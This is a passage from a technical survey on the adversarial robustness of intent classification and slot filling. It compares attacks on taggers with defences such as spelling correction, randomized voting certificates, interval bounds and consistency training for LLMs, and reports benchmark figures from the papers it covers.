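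The proof also assumes a limit on how far a small change in the input can move the vector, and this assumption is its weak point for text. If replacing "flight" with "plane" moves the utterance's vector by 1.0 instead of 0.2, a margin of 0.71 isn't enough. Spreading the anchors apart might make the encoder react more strongly to single words, since it has to map similar utterances with different intents to vectors pointing in very different directions. For example, "cancel the alarm" and "pause the alarm" differ by one word, but their vectors should be at right angles.

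According to its abstract, the 2023 method significantly improves robustness and retains excellent performance on normal examples. The abstract gives no scores for either, so we can't determine the cost to clean accuracy from it. The claim about clean text is plausible, since Pan and colleagues' contrastive training, which also separates utterances, raised clean intent accuracy by 1 point on average. Both methods apply to intents, not slots.

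### What changes when the target is a slot

Anyone designing an attack on a slot-filling model must first decide which words it may change. PLAT attacked noun phrases most often on all of its datasets, and in a request to an assistant, noun phrases are often the slot values. City names also tend to have similar word vectors, so a list of "synonyms" for "Boston" may contain "Chicago". An attack that made this swap and compared the model's output with the original slot values would count the correct answer, "Chicago", as an error.

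Even if an attack leaves the slot values unchanged, swapping "from" and "to" in the carrier phrase makes the old tags wrong. A sentence similarity check might miss this because only two words change. An attack on slots would therefore need to protect these words too, or relabel the text after each change. FreeLB++ could have the same problem, since a large enough perturbation might move the vector for "from" close to that of "to" while training still uses the old tags.

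The attack also needs a definition of success. Suppose every request has three slots, and the attack always makes the model predict the wrong type for one of them. Exact match accuracy under attack is 0 and the success rate is 100%, but slot F1 is still 0.67 because two of the three predicted slots are right.

When the metric is exact match, the attack should stop at the first broken slot, because further errors don't change the result. For slot F1, stopping there would underestimate the possible damage, since the attack might have broken the other two slots as well. The search also needs a score to minimise. If that score is the combined probability of all the correct tags, the attack may lower the probability of several tags slightly without changing any of the model's predictions.

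A search has fewer words to choose from in a short request. Under the benchmark's 30% limit, an attack could change two of the eight words in the flight request, and only five of the eight are outside the slots. Li and colleagues suggest that IMDB is harder to defend than AG News because longer texts offer more places to attack. By that reasoning, requests should be easier to defend than news articles, though each word in a short request also matters more.

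### Attacks on named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition is the closest task to slot filling in this literature, because it uses the same kind of tags and the same strict scoring. In *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023) altered only the words around the entities. They tested five ways of choosing which words to alter, including at random, by part of speech and by a gradient-based measure of how strongly a word interacts with the entities. They replaced the chosen words with random synonyms from WordNet or words proposed by a language model.

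Changing five words per sentence lowered a BERT tagger's F1 by about 10% to 20%. The damage was greatest when the words to change were chosen by gradient or, surprisingly, at random, although random changes also moved the sentences further from their original meaning. Replacing words with synonyms did much less harm than replacing them with words from the language model. Part of that difference may come from wrong labels, since a freely chosen word can change an entity's type. In the paper's example, replacing "rackets" with "guidance" turns "Wilson" from a company into a person.

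This is a weaker test than the attacks on classifiers because the method changes a fixed number of words instead of trying replacements on the tagger until it fails. The resulting F1 measures performance on difficult altered text, and a full search could lower it.

In *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023) used fixed test sets to compare changes to entities with changes to their context. On English news, one tagger's F1 was 91 on the original text, 87 after they shuffled entities of the same type between sentences, and 84 after a language model replaced up to three context words. Doing both lowered it to 82. F1 for spans alone fell by only 3 points, so most of the 9-point drop came from wrong types. An assistant would make the same kind of error if it found "San Jose" correctly but wrongly tagged it as the destination. Researchers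 testing attacks on slot filling should report both overall F1 and span-only F1, since span errors and type errors may call for different defences.

They also retrained the taggers with 60% of the doubly altered test sentences added to the training data, and tested on the remaining 40% and on the original test set:

| Language | Original text | Altered text | Clean cost | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
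| English | 91 → 90 | 82 → 87 | 1 | 5 |
| German | 83 → 89 | 75 → 85 | −6 | 10 |
| Hindi | 62 → 70 | 48 → 58 | −8 | 10 |

The sentences added for retraining were altered copies of sentences from the clean test set, so the retrained models had already seen much of its wording, with the correct tags. This probably inflates the clean scores, including the improvements in German and Hindi, and the true drop in English may be more than 1 point.

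### How much evidence there is for slot filling

None of the slot-filling defences described so far has been tested against a full search attack. Researchers who altered the test text did so in advance. The Hard version of NATURE comes closest, but its changes are chosen against a separate BERT model, so they don't target the defended model's own weaknesses.

Recent work does not appear to have filled the gap. *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (2025) still treats TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack as standard tests, and it deals with classification. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) tests intent classifiers on HWU, BANKING and CLINC. It uses GPT-4o to add keywords from a different intent to each utterance or to replace the original keywords with them. These are fixed test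 sets too, and replacing an utterance's keywords may well change its intent.

There seem to be few or no published search attacks on slot filling, and it is unknown how much clean accuracy a model would lose by resisting them. The attacks themselves would need little computation. If ATIS test utterances average ten words, attacking all 893 of them with 50 candidates per word would take at most about 450,000 queries, roughly the number of utterances a model processes in 100 training epochs on ATIS. Checking that the slot labels are still correct after each successful attack would take much more work.

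## Correction, voting and certificates at inference time

Three kinds of defence work at inference time: spelling correction, voting over altered copies of a request, and certificates. A certificate is a proof that no change from a given list can alter the model's answer. Nearly all experiments with these defences used models that classify whole sentences. The experiments closest to slot filling used spelling correction with models that label each word with a named-entity type or part of speech.

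### A word recogniser in front of the model

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a separate word recogniser in front of a classifier of film reviews. The recogniser, a small LSTM, predicts the intended word at each position. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "flihgt" and "flight" have the same representation.

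The recogniser can output only 10,000 words. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks for the rest:

- Pass-through leaves the word as the user typed it.
- The background fallback uses a second recogniser, trained on more reviews, with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.
- The neutral fallback replaces the word with "a".

The one-letter attack on BERT tries every change of one letter inside the longer words until the classifier makes an error. The two-letter attack keeps the most damaging single change and adds a second. After the Deadline is an ordinary spelling checker.

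| Defence | Clean accuracy | Clean cost | One-letter attack | Two-letter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90.3 | – | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 0.7 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 1.3 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 0.5 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, background | 89.3 | 1.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3 | 2.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

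The recogniser helps far more than adversarial training, which did not generalise to misspellings of new words. The neutral fallback is the most robust, although it gets 10.6% of words wrong in a test with misspellings, compared with 6.9% for the background fallback. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this robustness to the smaller number of distinct inputs an attacker can produce. If an attacker tries 100 misspellings of a word, about 30 distinct versions reach BERT with pass-through, 15 with the background fallback and 11 with the neutral one.

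The neutral fallback lowers clean accuracy more when names matter. On a paraphrase-detection task, it reduced clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% (ten of the 200 test pairs) because it replaced correctly spelled names outside the recogniser's vocabulary. Pass-through didn't lower clean accuracy on this task, and it raised accuracy under the one-letter attack from 60.0% to 84.5%.

In slot filling, the words the model has to find are often names. On SNIPS, a neutral fallback with a vocabulary from the training data would replace every test-set word that doesn't appear in that data. "Play something by taylor swift" could become "play something by a a". The tagger might still guess from "by" that an artist follows, and the assistant could then copy the original words back into the slot, because the recogniser keeps the number of words the same. But a tagger trained on ordinary requests would not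 have seen "a a" as an artist's name during training.

A corrector can do more harm by replacing a name with another name than by replacing it with "a". If it turns "Bari" into "Bali", the sentence is still fluent and the destination tag is still right, but the assistant may book a flight to the wrong place. Slot F1 misses this error if it compares only the span and type of each slot. Pruthi and colleagues tested only sentence classification, so their results don't show how often this happens.

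### When correction changes the number of words

Ordinary correctors can also split or join words, which shifts the tags. Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues, in *Towards an ASR error robust Spoken Language Understanding System*, give an example from speech recognition, where "netherlands" comes out as "nether lands". Suppose a corrector joins the two words again before tagging:

| Recognised text | weather | in | amsterdam | nether | lands | today |
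|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected text | weather | in | amsterdam | netherlands | today | |
| Tags for corrected text | O | O | B-city | I-city | B-date | |

If the program copies these five tags back in order, "lands" becomes the date and "today" gets no tag. An assistant can avoid the problem by taking its slot values from the corrected text. But the result may still count as wrong on a test set. LAUG's labels, for instance, match the garbled text, so a corrector that turned "lester" back into "Leicester" would lose points.

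Ruan and colleagues avoid the scoring problem by counting only slots whose full value appears in the recognised text, which leaves out the slots that speech recognition has damaged most. They also propose calling a model more robust only if its score rises on text with recognition errors and doesn't fall on correct transcripts. Their own defence, which trains on recognised text and ignores words with uncertain tags, raised slot F1 on ATIS from 95.21 to 95.37 on recognised text but lowered it from 96.03 to 95.98 on correct transcripts. Taken literally, this defence fails their test because of a 0.05-point loss, so the test needs some tolerance for chance variation.

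### Correction compared with noise training

Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, compared correction directly with training on noisy text. They rendered sentences as images, distorted most of them and read them back with text-recognition software. The correctors they tested were Hunspell, a widely used spelling checker, and Natas, a neural model that translates misread words into correct ones. The table gives F1 for named-entity recognition on English news.

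| Defence | Original text | 4% of words wrong | 16% of words wrong | 23% of words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 91.5 | 84.7 | 80.5 |
| Hunspell | 92.5 | 91.7 | 85.8 | 82.2 |
| Natas | 92.5 | 91.3 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| Noise training | 92.8 | 92.4 | 89.4 | 85.4 |

Noise training raised the tagger's score on the worst text by 4.9 points and Hunspell raised it by 1.7, while Natas lowered it. On part-of-speech tagging, which labels every word as a noun, verb and so on, Natas raised accuracy on the worst text from 86.8% to 89.0%. Natas generally corrected text more accurately than Hunspell but had trouble with words inside names, so a corrector can repair most of a sentence and still damage the words that a slot-filling model needs. Noise training beat both correctors on part-of-speech tagging too, reaching 91.4% on the worst text and losing 0.2 points on clean text.

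Correction can still lower accuracy on original text, even though the scores here didn't change. In preliminary experiments, both correctors did badly because they changed words that were already right, so Namysl and colleagues added every word in the test sets to the correctors' dictionaries. That makes the correctors unlikely to alter clean text, but a real assistant's dictionary can't contain every name its users will mention. In their 2020 work on noise-aware training, Namysl and colleagues had also tried a spelling checker in front of an entity tagger. It brought no benefit and lowered accuracy on the original text, but they don't say by how much.

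An assistant with a full list of the cities it covers or a user's contacts could protect those names from correction. Song titles and restaurant names are harder to protect because new ones appear all the time.

### A vote with a guarantee

Voting doesn't require deciding which words are misspelled. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) runs a classifier on many copies of a text, replacing each word at random with one from a list of similar words, and takes the most common prediction. If that prediction leads by a large enough margin, one can prove that no substitution of synonyms would have changed it.

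Suppose a user types "book a flight to Boston", and an attacker may replace "book" with "reserve" and "flight" with "plane". Each of the four words has a list of ten similar words, and the lists for a word and its synonym have nine words in common. The guarantee then works as follows:

1. A random copy of the original request could also be a copy of "reserve a plane to Boston" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
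2. The two requests therefore share 81% of their copies. The classifier gives the same predictions on those, so the vote share of any intent can differ by at most 0.19.
3. If booking a flight gets 80% of the votes and the runner-up gets 15%, the attacker can at worst change these shares to 61% and 34%. Booking a flight still wins.

In general, the guarantee holds if

winner's share − runner-up's share > 2q,

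where q is 1 minus the product of the overlaps, here 0.19. With shares of 60% and 35%, the margin of 0.25 would fall short of the required 0.38. The prediction might still survive every attack, but the proof would fail.

The program can only estimate the true vote shares, so it has to allow for sampling error. For the 21 intents of ATIS at 99% confidence, the formula from Ye and colleagues subtracts 0.06 from the example's spare margin of 0.27 when the program uses 5,000 copies, as they do. With 100 copies it would subtract 0.39, and the program could not guarantee that the intent is stable, though 100 votes may be plenty for choosing it.

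Longer lists make the vote more stable but make the meaning of the text less clear. The table shows results for a convolutional network on film reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews that the vote classifies correctly with a guarantee.

| Words per list (at most) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 50 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 250 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
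| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, reported 89% clean accuracy for an undefended network of the same type, so lists of 100 words lower it by about 1 point. They also found that following chains of synonyms links 19,122 of their 50,000 vocabulary words into a single group, which includes both "good" and "bad". Ye and colleagues build their lists from such chains and keep the most similar words, which may explain why clean accuracy falls sharply with lists of 1,000. *Text-CRS* (2023) criticises earlier voting methods for treating every synonym as equally likely, and instead draws closer synonyms more often.

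SAFER's certified accuracy on film reviews with BERT is 87.4%. Undefended BERT scored 91% on clean reviews and 20.1% under a word-substitution attack. SAFER does not do this well on every task. On Amazon reviews, which have five classes, its certified accuracy with a convolutional network is only 24.9%.

Ye and colleagues did not test slot filling, but their proof covers any single label that a model computes from a sentence. One could therefore apply it to each tag, using the same 5,000 copies. Guaranteeing an exact match would require certifying the intent and every tag, so one word with an uncertain tag would void the guarantee. The synonym lists would also have to exclude swaps such as "from" for "to".

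### Why masking suits short requests badly

RanMASK hides random words instead of replacing them, so it needs no synonym list. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to ranking search results, explains that masking helps because, if an attacker has altered only a few words and the defence hides most of the text, few masked copies contain many of the altered words.

If all but four words of a 44-word news article are hidden in each copy, a single altered word appears in 4/44, or 9%, of the copies. With five altered words, about 39% of the copies contain at least one. An attacker who changes five words can therefore move the vote by at most 39 percentage points, so a prediction with 95% of the votes keeps at least 56%.

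*MaskPure* (2024) gives RanMASK's accuracy on AG News at different masking rates, along with the number of changed words that the guarantee covers for the median article:

| Words hidden | Accuracy | Changed words covered |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 |

Covering five changed words instead of one lowers clean accuracy by 5.1 points. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) also finds that RanMASK loses more clean accuracy than other defences and that its masking rate needs tuning. Against the phrase-level attack MAYA, RanMASK's accuracy on AG News was only 19.8%.

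The trade-off is much harsher for short requests. In the eight-word flight request from San Jose to NYC, each word appears in 5/8 of the copies if the defence leaves five words visible. One altered word could change more than half of the votes, so even a unanimous vote carries no guarantee. Any guarantee requires hiding at least five of the eight words. With three words visible, "NYC" appears in 38% of the copies, and both words of "San Jose" appear together in only 11%.

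An intent classifier might handle this, since "flight" alone may be enough to identify the request. A tagger needs the slot values or enough context to infer them. With two words hidden, "flights to San Jose" and "flights to NYC tomorrow" both become "flights to ___ ___". The last word is part of the city in the first request and a date in the second, so no tagger can label both correctly from the masked text. Leaving slot values visible would avoid the problem, but the model would first have to locate them.

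Even in classification, part of the apparent robustness may come from misleading the attack's search for errors. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a model trained on randomly masked text did best when it predicted from a single masked copy and became easier to attack as it averaged over more, even though more copies should make a vote more reliable. The paper concludes that the random predictions were mostly misleading the search, much as SAFER's vote counts did in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

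### Insertions, deletions and newer results

SAFER and RanMASK assume that the attacker keeps the number of words the same, so their guarantees don't cover inserted fillers. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers insertions, deletions and substitutions by voting over copies of the text with random words deleted. Deleting words can turn texts of different lengths into the same shorter text, so an altered text and its original still share many copies.

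AdaptDel deletes a larger share of the words in long texts, which can lose more without becoming unclear. On four classification tasks, it increased the number of edits that the guarantee covers by over 50% on average compared with earlier methods, and its clean accuracy was at most 2 points lower. The paper also reports an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude, but this counts all the altered texts that the guarantee covers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 200 words, one more substitution multiplies that count by up to ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude may amount to only four or five more edits.

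The improvement was smaller on short texts, so the method may help assistants less, since requests to them are usually short. Deletion is also harder to combine with tagging than masking is, because a deleted word leaves no position to tag. A program could record the original position of each remaining word and count votes on that word's tag only from the copies that contain it, but Huang and colleagues tested only classification.

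*CluCERT* (2025) extends voting to large language models, using copies of the input in which similar words replace some of the originals. It too defines the vote over class labels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that standard voting guarantees apply to classification, not to generated sequences. This also matters for language models that write out slots and values as text. The model may produce different lists of slots for two copies, so the program would need a rule for which answers count as the same vote.

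### Interval bounds

Jia and colleagues get a guarantee without voting by training a model so that a single calculation can cover every allowed combination of substitutions. The median film review in their test data has 10^31 such combinations, far too many to try one by one.

The calculation tracks the lowest and highest value that each number inside the model could take. Suppose the attacker may replace "flight" with "plane" or "trip", and the model represents each word with two numbers:

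| Word | First number | Second number | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| plane | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| trip | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Here the margin is the score for booking a flight minus the runner-up's score, which the model computes as 2 × first number − second number − 0.5. The first number lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. The margin is therefore at least

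2 × 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The lower bound stays above zero, so none of the three words can change the intent. The true minimum is 0.7, for "trip". The bound is lower because it combines the first number of "plane" with the second number of "trip", a pair that no real word has. In a deep network this gap grows from layer to layer, and the bounds for an ordinary model are usually too wide to prove that the prediction can't change.

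Jia and colleagues therefore make narrow bounds part of the training:

loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Training starts with small intervals and a small κ, and both increase as it proceeds. The table gives results for a convolutional network on film reviews. The attack uses a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters the most damaging substitutions it has found.

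| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Data augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The true accuracy against the worst substitutions must lie between the two columns. That range is very narrow for the defended model but runs from 0.3% to 35.2% for the augmented model.

The defence lowers clean accuracy considerably, from 89% to 81% on film reviews and from 83% to 79% for a simpler model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The defended film-review model gets only 86% right even on its training data, and making it larger didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. With Ye and colleagues' own synonym lists, the same interval method reached 79.7% certified accuracy, slightly below SAFER's 81.2% with the same type of network.

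The guarantee covers only the substitutions on the list, and Jia and colleagues allow each word at most eight neighbours. Setting aside the large group that contains "good" and "bad", 79% of the vocabulary has no neighbours, so the attacker can't change those words. The guarantee doesn't cover inserted fillers, deleted words, paraphrases or misspellings, although the method could in principle include misspellings as extra neighbours. The certificate shows that the allowed changes would not alter an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which researchers can identify using labels that an assistant in use doesn't have.

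Certifying a slot-filling model would require a bound for every tag. Requests are short, which leaves fewer words to perturb. However, many slot-filling models use LSTM layers, and models with these layers had a certified accuracy of only 63.0% on film reviews. Jia and colleagues did not test tagging, and they leave open whether the method can give useful bounds for tasks such as translation, where the output is also a sequence.

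### Refusing uncertain requests

When an error seems likely, an assistant can also ask the user to rephrase instead of answering. The loss in clean accuracy then includes ordinary requests that the model would have handled correctly but the assistant declined to answer.

The simplest rule refuses whenever the model's confidence is low. Jia and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how well this could work. They looked at reviews that a model classified correctly until the attack changed them, and checked how often it had been more than 70% confident in the correct class before the attack:

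| Training | More than 70% confident |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% |
| Data augmentation | 87% |
| Interval bounds | 14% |

Low confidence on the original review is therefore a good warning that an attack could succeed after interval training, but it is almost useless after ordinary training. An assistant under attack receives only the altered text, however, and these figures don't show how confident the models were on that text. Jia and colleagues also don't report how many harmless reviews would be refused at a 70% threshold.

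A stricter rule refuses every request without a certificate. SAFER's synonym lists work in both directions, so if the altered text has a certificate, the original text must get the same answer. An attacker who stays within the lists can then cause a refusal but cannot change an accepted answer, apart from a small chance of sampling error. With lists of 100 words, clean accuracy was 88.1% and certified accuracy 81.2%, so of every 100 clean reviews, this rule would refuse about 7 that the vote had classified correctly. If refusals count as errors, clean accuracy is about 8 points lower than the undefended network's.

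These figures come from film reviews, and refusals could affect more requests in slot filling because each request can have several slots. If a request has three slots and the assistant wrongly refuses to fill each one 7% of the time, independently, about 20% of clean requests would trigger at least one unnecessary question. The question could be short, though. If only the destination is uncertain, the assistant can ask "Where to?" instead of rejecting the whole request, and that question would annoy the user less than a wrong booking.

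### Computing cost per request

A word recogniser adds one run of a small model to each request. Interval bounds add almost no computation to an ordinary prediction. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, whereas the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours. During training, however, interval bounds make each pass through the data take two to four times as long.

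Voting takes far more computation. SAFER runs the classifier 5,000 times to certify one text, and AdaptDel uses 1,000 runs for a prediction and 4,000 for its certificate. For large models that process both images and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* gives the usual requirement as tens to hundreds of thousands of runs per input and calls this impractical. Certifying the 893 test utterances of ATIS with 5,000 copies each would take about 4.5 million runs, about as many as in 1,000 passes through the ATIS training set. That is feasible for a one-off test on a small model, but an assistant would have to repeat the 5,000 runs for every request while the user waits.

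## Large language models as intent classifiers and slot fillers

A large language model writes its answer as text, which a program must then convert into an intent and a set of slots. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned such models for both tasks and then tried to make them robust. On average, its method recovered more of the performance lost to perturbations than plain data augmentation did, with about a tenth of the added data. The paper gives no clean scores for the defended models, so the method's effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

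### Writing the tags as text

They used ATIS, SNIPS and the English part of MASSIVE, a dataset of voice-assistant requests with 60 intents and 56 slot labels. In the simplest output format, the model writes one tag per word. For "wake me up at five am this week", the correct output is "Other Other Other Other time time date date". The number of tags has to match the number of words, and one missing tag shifts all the later ones.

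A better format is to number the words of the request from 0 and have the model write each number with its tag. If words 4 and 5 are "five am", the output "4 time, 5 time" unambiguously tags those two words. The model doesn't repeat the words, so it can't miscopy them.

| Model | ATIS intent | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent | SNIPS slot F1 | MASSIVE intent | MASSIVE slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
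| Joint BERT | 97.5 | 95.8 | 98.6 | 96.7 | 89.4 | 80.4 |
| GPT-3.5, ten examples in the prompt | 93.2 | 73.5 | 94.4 | 49.1 | 67.2 | 31.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, tags only | 98.4 | 86.0 | 97.9 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 75.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, numbered words | 98.2 | 94.3 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 88.0 | 80.5 |

Numbering the words raises slot F1 by 5 to 8 points and hardly affects intent classification. Even with numbered words, the fine-tuned LLaMA only matches joint BERT on MASSIVE and scores about 2 points lower on slots in the other two datasets, although it is dozens of times larger. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gained only 0.3 points in slot F1 on MASSIVE. GPT-3.5, which had no training on the task, did far worse on slots than on intents.

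### Sound-alikes, synonyms and paraphrases

Qiang and colleagues altered the test sets in three ways. They replaced up to three words per utterance with similar-sounding words ("when" became "wynn") or with WordNet synonyms, and had a language model paraphrase whole utterances. An automatic similarity score filtered out alterations too different from the original. The table gives clean and perturbed scores on MASSIVE. The clean scores vary slightly because each perturbed set has its own clean counterpart.

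| Perturbation | LLaMA-7B intent | LLaMA-7B slot F1 | Joint BERT intent | Joint BERT slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alikes | 89.2 → 74.3 | 79.4 → 47.0 | 90.2 → 70.8 | 80.5 → 42.3 |
| Synonyms | 89.2 → 76.8 | 80.8 → 72.9 | 90.4 → 78.3 | 80.8 → 74.8 |
| Paraphrases | 87.8 → 80.2 | 81.6 → 68.4 | 89.3 → 83.0 | 82.8 → 71.7 |

(The paper prints LLaMA's clean intent score for paraphrases as 82.8, but only 87.8 fits the relative drop it reports.)

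The larger model handles sound-alikes better than the smaller model does, but the other two perturbations slightly worse. Its extra pre-training evidently gave little general protection against changes in wording.

Some of these drops probably come from wrong labels. On SNIPS, Qiang and colleagues' paraphrases lowered joint BERT's slot F1 from 96.7 to 58.7 and LLaMA's from 94.4 to 55.6. When Sengupta and colleagues had people paraphrase SNIPS requests without changing the slot values, BERT lost only about 2 points. Qiang and colleagues used a program that could rewrite the slot values too, and they generated the new slot labels automatically, so many of the apparent errors may be altered song titles or misplaced labels.

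The intent labels have a similar problem, because every altered utterance keeps its original label. In one published example, "create an alarm for today at ten am" became "set a reminder for today at ten am". The defended model predicted the alarm intent, while the undefended model predicted the calendar intent, which the paper counts as a failure even though a user who asked for a reminder might well prefer it.

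### The consistency loss

The defence, prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), trains on pairs of clean and altered utterances with

loss = λ₁ × clean loss + λ₂ × perturbed loss + λ₃ × consistency loss.

The first two terms amount to ordinary augmentation. The third is a relative of logit pairing that compares the model's output probabilities for the two utterances, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m, this is

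JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the model gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9 for the clean utterance and 0.6 for the altered one, with the rest on one other tag. The average is (0.75, 0.25), and JS is about 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from clean to altered. JS also can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so a single badly garbled word can't dominate the loss.

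For sound-alikes and synonyms, the program computes JS at each position of the output and takes the mean. Paraphrases can differ in length, so for them it averages the probabilities over each whole output and compares the two averages, which loses the order of the tags. If the model tags "Boston" as the origin and "Denver" as the destination in the original but swaps the tags in the paraphrase, the two averages can be identical and the consistency loss zero. Only the ordinary loss on the paraphrase penalises that mistake.

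Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, make a similar criticism of losses that compare whole outputs, since an answer can stay similar overall while one important name or number changes. They instead split the output into segments and penalise those that drift most. They tested this on summaries, but averaging over a whole output can also hide a change in a slot value, because slot values are short.

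### How much PPCL recovers, and with how much data

The table shows the percentage of LLaMA-7B's relative drop on MASSIVE that each kind of training removed. The original training set has 11,514 utterances.

| Training | Added utterances | Intent: sound-alikes | Intent: synonyms | Intent: paraphrases | Slots: sound-alikes | Slots: synonyms | Slots: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss without perturbed loss | 3,000–6,000 | 5 | 13 | 9 | 19 | 19 | 6 |
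| Augmentation | 3,000–6,000 | 46 | 60 | 31 | 55 | 47 | 45 |
| Augmentation | about 50,000 | 45 | 71 | 57 | 51 | 53 | 74 |
| PPCL | 3,000–6,000 | 47 | 73 | 57 | 62 | 85 | 60 |

PPCL recovers an average of 59% of the drop in intent accuracy and 69% of the drop in slot F1. Augmentation with the same amount of data recovers 46% and 49%, so the consistency loss helps, but it helps little without correct labels for the altered text, as the first row shows.

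PPCL's lead over augmentation shrinks to 1 percentage point for intents and 10 for slots when augmentation adds 50,000 utterances. The slot lead overstates the difference in F1, because synonyms lowered slot scores only slightly, so a small improvement counts as a large recovery. If the clean scores stayed the same, PPCL's average lead in slot F1 would be about 1.4 points. The larger augmentation does better on paraphrased slots, where the consistency loss ignores order.

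A team that can easily generate altered utterances might therefore prefer plain augmentation, although it would have to train on about four times as many utterances. More data didn't always help, and for sound-alikes, adding 50,000 utterances worked slightly worse than adding 3,000.

Unlike the recovery rate used for Noise-SF, these recoveries compare relative drops, which can shrink because a defence does worse on clean text. With synonyms, PPCL reduced the relative drop in slot F1 from 9.7% to 1.4%. The published figures would fit a rise in the perturbed score from 72.9 to 79.6 if the clean score stayed at 80.8, but also a rise to only 73.9 if the clean score fell to 75.

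The results don't directly show such a large fall, but some are suspiciously good. On ATIS, the defended model's slot F1 was 0.7% higher on sound-alikes than on the original text. This is probably partly because the same methods generated the training and test perturbations, but a lower clean score could also contribute.

### Later tests of consistency training

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) retested PPCL on four newer Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They varied the instructions around each input rather than the user's words, and they trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 from other tasks. PPCL usually did no better than training on varied instructions with only one wording in each batch. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wording remained at 40% to 57% of performance.

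PPCL made the Llama models' outputs more consistent on the tasks they had trained on, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. An assistant has a fixed set of intents and slots, so the results on familiar tasks are more relevant, and even on those PPCL was only slightly ahead. Training on varied wordings had already made the outputs two to five times more consistent than training on a single wording, which left little for PPCL's extra loss term to improve. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned that term's weight only on the two smaller models, so better settings might have helped the larger ones.

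In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) train a model without labels to give consistent answers across different versions of a prompt. The model answers each version, and the majority answer becomes the training target for all of them. They report improvements even on prompt formats left out of training. However, the majority answer can be wrong, and applying the method to slot filling would first require deciding when two lists of slots count as the same answer.

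### Examples in the prompt as a defence

Prompting avoids fine-tuning. In *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT slot-filling requests with the same five kinds of noise as Noise-SF. As a defence, they put ten randomly chosen examples in the prompt. The examples were either whole utterances with their slots or only slot values with their types, and came from clean or artificially altered text.

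| Examples in the prompt | Clean | Typos | Speech | Paraphrase | Verbosity | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 40.7 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 65.5 |
| Whole utterances, clean | 76.9 | 58.7 | 68.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 74.2 |
| Whole utterances, altered | 68.2 | 65.0 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 61.8 | 73.0 |
| Slot values, clean | 74.1 | 62.2 | 55.4 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| Slot values, altered | 78.4 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 70.4 |

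Examples of either kind raise F1 on typos by at least 18 points. Choosing altered utterances instead of clean ones loses 8.7 points on clean text and gains 2.3 on noisy text on average. With slot values, altered examples instead do better on clean text and worse on noisy text. Neither pattern is reliable, because each test set has only 30 utterances and one slot can change the score by a point or two. The paper also highlights the best of several selection strategies, chosen from the test results, which favours the defence.

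A second experiment, on SNIPS, suggests that the examples mainly help the model learn the task. Adding whole utterances as examples raised F1 by 7.5 points on clean text, 6.8 on typos and 7.4 on simulated speech errors. When the input combined typos, speech errors and irrelevant text, F1 rose only from 26.1 to 30.7.

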